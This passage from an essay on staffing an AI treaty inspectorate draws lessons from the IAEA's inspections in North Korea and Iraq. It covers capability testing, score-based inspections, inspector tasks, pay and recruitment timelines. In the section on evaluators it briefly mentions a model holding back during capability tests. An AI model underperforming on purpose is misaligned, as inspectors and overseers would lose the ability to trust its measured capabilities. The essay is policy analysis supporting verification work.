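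A model's test result also depends on how testers elicit its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview's result on AISI's practice network depended on the token budget, so an inspector and the accused state could test the same model with different budgets, report opposite results, and both be accurate. An isotopic analysis can also go wrong, but the amount of plutonium in a sample doesn't depend on how long the laboratory spends analyzing it.

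The accused state could also say that the tester caused the result by giving the model hints or training it further. This would sometimes be true, as the noughts and crosses result in the auditing game showed. North Korea couldn't have argued that taking samples had created several separation campaigns.

Inspectors could test this defence by giving the same software, hints and training to a reference model known to lack the ability. If it improved as much as the suspect model, the inspectors had probably taught both. If only the suspect model improved, the state's explanation would be much less convincing. The noughts and crosses result would have failed this check. The two models would need similar general ability, though, or the state could reply that its model had learned faster.

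A defender of capability testing could accept all of this and still want inspectors to use scores, because evidence can justify an inspection without proving a breach. The plutonium samples gave the agency a reason to ask for access, and the agreement required only that the existing information be inadequate.

Suppose a treaty limits training compute, and inspectors put the chance of an illegal run at 10%. They then find that the state's model scores much higher than its declared training would suggest. If such a score would appear 60% of the time after an illegal run and 20% of the time without one, perhaps because of better algorithms, the chance of a breach rises to 25%:

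(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

The state would still probably be innocent, but inspectors would have good reason to ask for its training records. If the records and a few reruns explained the score, the inquiry could end. The 60% and 20% are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for real models. The parties would need to agree on how to estimate them before any state came under suspicion.

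This reply is convincing for a compute limit, but it creates a risk of abuse. A rival could use any surprising score to demand entry to a sensitive laboratory, then treat a refusal as a breach. North Korea made a similar complaint, saying Washington had planned to charge it with refusing a special inspection. A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring a council that neither rival controls to approve score-based inspections, or by limiting each side to a few a year. For a yearly limit, negotiators would have to agree on a number, which Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to do.

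Scores would have to meet a higher standard under a capability limit. An inspection could confirm which weights the testers had used and whether their records were complete, but there might be no hidden training run to find. The score would be the main evidence of the breach, so a second laboratory would have to repeat the result before the parties could fairly treat it as proof.

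## Iraq in 1991 and the staff an inspectorate needs

The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration by measuring the material North Korea handed over. Similar checks in Iraq in the 1980s did not detect a secret programme to enrich uranium for bombs. Inspectors uncovered that programme in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, with help from enrichment and weapons specialists lent by governments. An AI inspectorate would also have to decide which specialists to employ permanently and which to borrow.

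### What the nuclear inspectors were trained to check

Before the war, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to confirm that Iraq's declared nuclear material was still there. Thorne (1992) says in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the facilities they checked, mainly two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, took up little more than a quarter of the site.

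David Kay, an American who later led three inspections in Iraq, thought this was far too narrow. Kay (1993), in *Iraqi Inspections*, said that Tuwaitha had 80 other buildings and that the inspectors never asked to enter any of them. They would have learned something even from being refused. The agency's defence is that its safeguards covered declared material, not whole sites, and that no government had asked it for a special inspection. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, accept much of this defence.

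The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, and Baker and colleagues based their subgoals for AI verification on that distinction. In Iraq the agency concentrated on correctness, but even there it missed about six grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly separated, half of it from fuel the agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Its inspections were also predictable. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to divert its safeguarded bomb-grade uranium after the inspectors' November 1990 visit.

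Hardly anyone was looking for Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, which used machines called calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so that it can be collected separately. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, then abandoned them for a more efficient process. Davis and Kay blame intelligence agencies and independent experts as well as the IAEA for overlooking calutrons. So hiring weapons specialists in the 1980s might not have helped much unless someone had also asked what was in the other buildings.

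### Who identified the programme

The UN Security Council ordered the new inspections in a resolution on 3 April 1991. The IAEA set up an Action Team with a head, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. Its first inspection team, with 35 members, left for Baghdad 41 days after the resolution. The inspection team included experienced safeguards inspectors, enrichment and weapons experts supplied by governments, and people who dealt with unexploded bombs, unsafe buildings and radiation.

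The team split into two groups. One group looked for the declared nuclear fuel and soon found most of it, with Iraqi help. The other examined the ruins of Tuwaitha to work out what Iraq had done there. It saw that someone had done more damage to some buildings after the bombing and scattered debris to hide traces, but it found no proof of enrichment.

The team also visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq said it made transformers. The inspectors noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than making transformers would require, and they took photographs. Veterans of the American calutron programme later studied the pictures. An Iraqi defector also described a huge calutron project. The inspectors had collected good evidence, but they needed help from people with much older knowledge to understand it.

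Meanwhile an American photo interpreter noticed that Iraqis were digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as the team was leaving. By luck, he had seen the same shapes in wartime pictures of another site. Kay recounted this in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), where he described the first mission as more or less a normal IAEA inspection.

That first team had the legal right to go anywhere in Iraq and included specialists, but it came home without proof. The second team got the proof when it stopped telling Iraq in advance where it was going. On 28 June it arrived unannounced at a military camp near Fallujah. The guards kept the team out but let a few members climb a water tower, and from there they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other members drove round and photographed the trucks, which were carrying calutron magnets. Iraq declared its enrichment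 work nine days later.

The borrowed specialists made mistakes too. At Al Atheer, Iraq's main site for bomb development, an inspector from an American weapons laboratory told Kay that it couldn't be a weapons site because it didn't meet the latest US workplace safety standards. Modern bomb designers thought Iraq's simulation software was primitive, but veterans of the early American and British programmes found it much better than what they had used in the 1950s and 1960s. Kay called the underlying error "mirror imaging", the assumption that everyone will do a job the way you do it.

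AI specialists could easily repeat this error. An engineer used to the newest data centres might dismiss a warehouse of old chips with slow connections, although a state hiding a training run might settle for such equipment.

### Borrowed experts and borrowed intelligence

Very few IAEA staff had ever worked on a weapons programme, so the agency had to borrow specialists nominated by the five recognised nuclear powers. Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that the agency's director general disliked having strangers from national laboratories on his teams, and that some people accused inspectors, including Kay, of working for intelligence services.

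American intelligence was essential, but it came with conditions. Washington told Kay's team where the discs were but forbade him to show the Iraqis the satellite photographs. When he asked about the discs, the Iraqis said they didn't know what he was talking about. The intelligence was also sometimes wrong. Photo interpreters had assured the team that the camp near Fallujah had no back exit, but it did.

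Kay took his teams to an American and British facility in Bahrain for briefings, and he sometimes reported back there after a mission. He argued that briefings would not improve unless inspectors corrected the intelligence agencies' mistakes. This is a good argument for accuracy, but reporting back would badly damage trust in an AI treaty. China would be right to call it espionage if inspectors briefed American intelligence after visiting a Chinese laboratory.

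Some expert help carries less risk. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how specialists from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped define a model of a secret nuclear facility. The model sets out the equipment and knowledge such a facility would need and how long the facility would take to process a significant quantity of material. American and Chinese engineers could define a similar model of a secret data centre without seeing each other's real data centres.

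In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the agency's Iraq office, recommends staffing sensitive fieldwork with experts from different parts of the world, and more than one in each speciality, to protect against bias. This is also expensive, since the inspectorate has to find at least two experts in even the scarcest specialities.

### The tasks of an AI inspectorate

The table lists the main tasks and who already does something similar. The last column is a rough judgement based on the work that AISI and CAISI publish.

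| Task | What inspectors would do | Closest existing skills | Fit with institute staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Count chips and match serial numbers to a declaration | Nuclear material accountants | Poor |
| Supply-chain records | Trace orders through factories, dealers and front companies | Export-control investigators, forensic accountants | Poor |
| Metering and seals | Measure power use and detect tampering | Electrical engineers, nuclear safeguards technicians | Poor, apart from the statistics |
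| Hardware and firmware forensics | Check chips and their built-in software for alterations | Chip designers, hardware security laboratories | Partial |
| Log audit | Compare records of computing jobs with other evidence | Data-centre engineers, cyber investigators | Good |
| Interviews | Question engineers and managers and compare their accounts | Weapons inspectors, accident investigators | Poor |
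| Satellite imagery | Find large sites and watch for changes | Photo interpreters | Poor |
| Chain of custody | Show that nobody has altered a drive, a chip or a set of weights since inspectors collected it | Chemical weapons laboratories, forensic scientists | Partial |
| Evaluation | Test what a model can do | The institutes | Very good |
| Report writing | Separate facts from inferences for governments to act on | Nuclear and chemical inspectorates, the institutes | Good |

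The Iraqi inspections show why several of these tasks need experienced people. Before the war, photo interpreters had dismissed Tarmiya as unimportant, partly because they saw no fences and no power lines. The site needed no fence because a military exclusion zone surrounded the whole area, and Iraq had buried the power cable because someone had told the Iraqis that interpreters look for power. Anyone proposing to find hidden data centres by their power lines should assume that a state will bury them too.

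Interviews were also difficult because, according to Baute, Iraq tended to let inspectors speak only to a spokesperson for each technical area until August 1995. Whistleblowers were rarer than the size of the programme would suggest. About 20,000 people worked on it, and if each had even a 2% independent chance per year of reporting it, as in the earlier example, a report would have been almost certain. But governments never learned of its full extent. Kay explained that Iraq punished the relatives of people who talked, so most defectors never reported to Western governments.

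The chain of custody matters most when the inspected state is trying to get the evidence back. In September 1991 a team of 45 found records of Iraq's bomb programme in central Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. Its members had hidden papers and hard disks in their clothes. They had no fax machine, so they read some documents to headquarters over the phone. AI inspectors in the same position could at least read out a cryptographic fingerprint of each disk, which needs only 64 characters.

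### Nuclear tools with AI counterparts

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers whether each of 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states could have a counterpart for AI models or compute, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of research papers, company announcements, patents, chip shipments and similar material | High |
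| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about their compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low |

The open-source database is feasible because nobody has to consent to it. The IAEA's version searches the web automatically and updates twice a day. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming or rejecting entries. A small research group could start an AI version, and the institutes already have people who could judge whether a technical paper matters.

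Krawec rates the hardware list low because a central body would need the power to demand it, though counting equipment is technically much simpler than many other verification methods. Yet a compute treaty would need the list more than any other tool. The database and voluntary reports could give inspectors a reason to ask about a site, but they couldn't show that a state had declared all its chips. The IAEA compares states' reports with its own inspectors' findings and what others publish, and Krawec recommends the same combination for AI.

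### Numbers, pay and training

The IAEA's safeguards department had 564 professional staff at the end of 2008, including 246 inspectors, according to the agency's training slides. Another 108 professionals from support divisions could join inspections. The agency carried out 2,036 inspections that year, about eight per full inspector. The workload has grown since. In 2024 the agency performed more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

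If each inspector carried out eight inspections a year, visiting 100 declared data centres once a month would take about 150 inspectors. A permanent presence would take far more, because one post staffed day and night needs about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays. If an American and a Chinese inspector had to be on duty at each of the 100 sites at all times, the inspectorate would need about 1,000 people for that job alone.

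Low pay would make it harder to recruit technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector, and they warn against overstretching them. An IAEA vacancy for a training post, reposted by UN Channel, offered a tax-free base salary from $84,672 plus allowances, a pension and six weeks' leave. That package may attract a nuclear accountant, but an engineer who has run large training jobs could probably earn several times as much at an AI company.

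Assuming each member of staff costs $250,000 a year, including travel and overheads, an inspectorate of 250 would cost about $62 million a year before it bought any equipment. Australia's AI Safety Institute has a yearly budget of less than an eighth of that total.

The IAEA recruits people from varied backgrounds and trains them to be inspectors. Its introductory course, which has lasted ten weeks, covers measuring nuclear material, auditing accounts, the legal background, and looking for signs of undeclared activity. The inspections at Tuwaitha had not included a search for such signs. The agency also runs a ten-month traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals.

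### Whether evaluators should form the core

Some people would build an inspectorate around the institutes' evaluators, because only they understand the models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives this view some support, arguing that inspectors need to be as capable as the people they inspect when they verify capabilities, but not when they verify physical things. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one, but someone who has never tried to get the best out of a model is unlikely to notice that a test was too easy or that the model was holding back.

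Most of the people who know how to train the largest models work for the companies that build them, so the claim that only evaluators understand the models is much weaker. Evaluators usually start with a finished model a developer has handed over, much like the IAEA's safeguards staff in the 1980s, who knew a great deal about the material Iraq had declared. The counterpart of the weapons specialist is an engineer who has run large training jobs and could recognise one from its cables, cooling and job records.

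The alternative is to recruit inspectors for other skills and call in evaluators as advisers. The inspections in Iraq mostly support this approach. About half the members of the early teams were support staff, including interpreters, medical staff and communications specialists. Thorne adds that the IAEA's inspectors could start quickly because they had already worked together in an established organisation, whereas the UN's chemical and missile teams took longer to train and organise. Specialists were most useful when they joined people who already knew how to run an inspection.

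But advisers are useful only if someone knows when to call them. For years the inspectors at Tuwaitha didn't ask about the neighbouring buildings, so they had nothing to show a specialist. The IAEA now has a group for each state, with staff from different backgrounds who evaluate all the information about it and plan inspections. An AI inspectorate should include evaluators and training engineers in such groups from the start, even if it only occasionally sends them into the field.

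For a compute limit, the advisers' model is clearly better, because most of the work would be counting chips, checking meters and tracing purchases. Under a capability limit, evaluators would have to run the tests themselves, and the inspectorate would need many more of them. They still shouldn't run all of it, because finding undeclared models would remain other people's job.

### How long recruitment and retraining would take

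The nuclear precedents range from weeks to decades.

| Precedent | Time |
|---|---|
| First inspection team in Iraq, from existing staff and borrowed specialists | 6 weeks |
| IAEA introductory course | 10 weeks |
| IAEA traineeship | 10 months |
| Growth of the Iraq team from three professionals to more than 20 | 11 years |
| Growth of the IAEA's safeguards staff from 8 to 282 | 22 years |

The six-week figure makes building an inspectorate look too quick, because the IAEA already had trained inspectors and the Security Council had just imposed inspections on a defeated country. The last two figures make it look too slow, because the agency grew as its work grew and wasn't trying to expand as fast as possible.

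An experienced evaluator could probably become a useful inspector in six months to a year, with a course of about ten weeks followed by supervised visits. A nuclear inspector or an electrical engineer might need about a year to learn how data centres and training runs work. Staffing hardware forensics would take longer, because few people have the skills and chip companies also hire them.

Building a full inspectorate would take several years. If it recruited 60 people a year and lost 15% of its staff each year, it would have 60 people after one year, about 154 after three and about 249 after six. If nobody left, it would reach 240 after four years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends preparing before governments urgently want an agreement, and the time it takes to build up staff is a good reason to start with recruitment.

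People who leave also take their knowledge with them. So many of the Iraq team left at the end of 1993 that only its leader provided continuity, and the newcomers had to rebuild what the team had known. They recorded more of it in structured databases and shared information more widely. By November 2002 most of the senior staff had changed again, but the databases and some former inspectors were available. Within three months of resuming inspections, the agency had dealt with most of the concerns that governments had raised.
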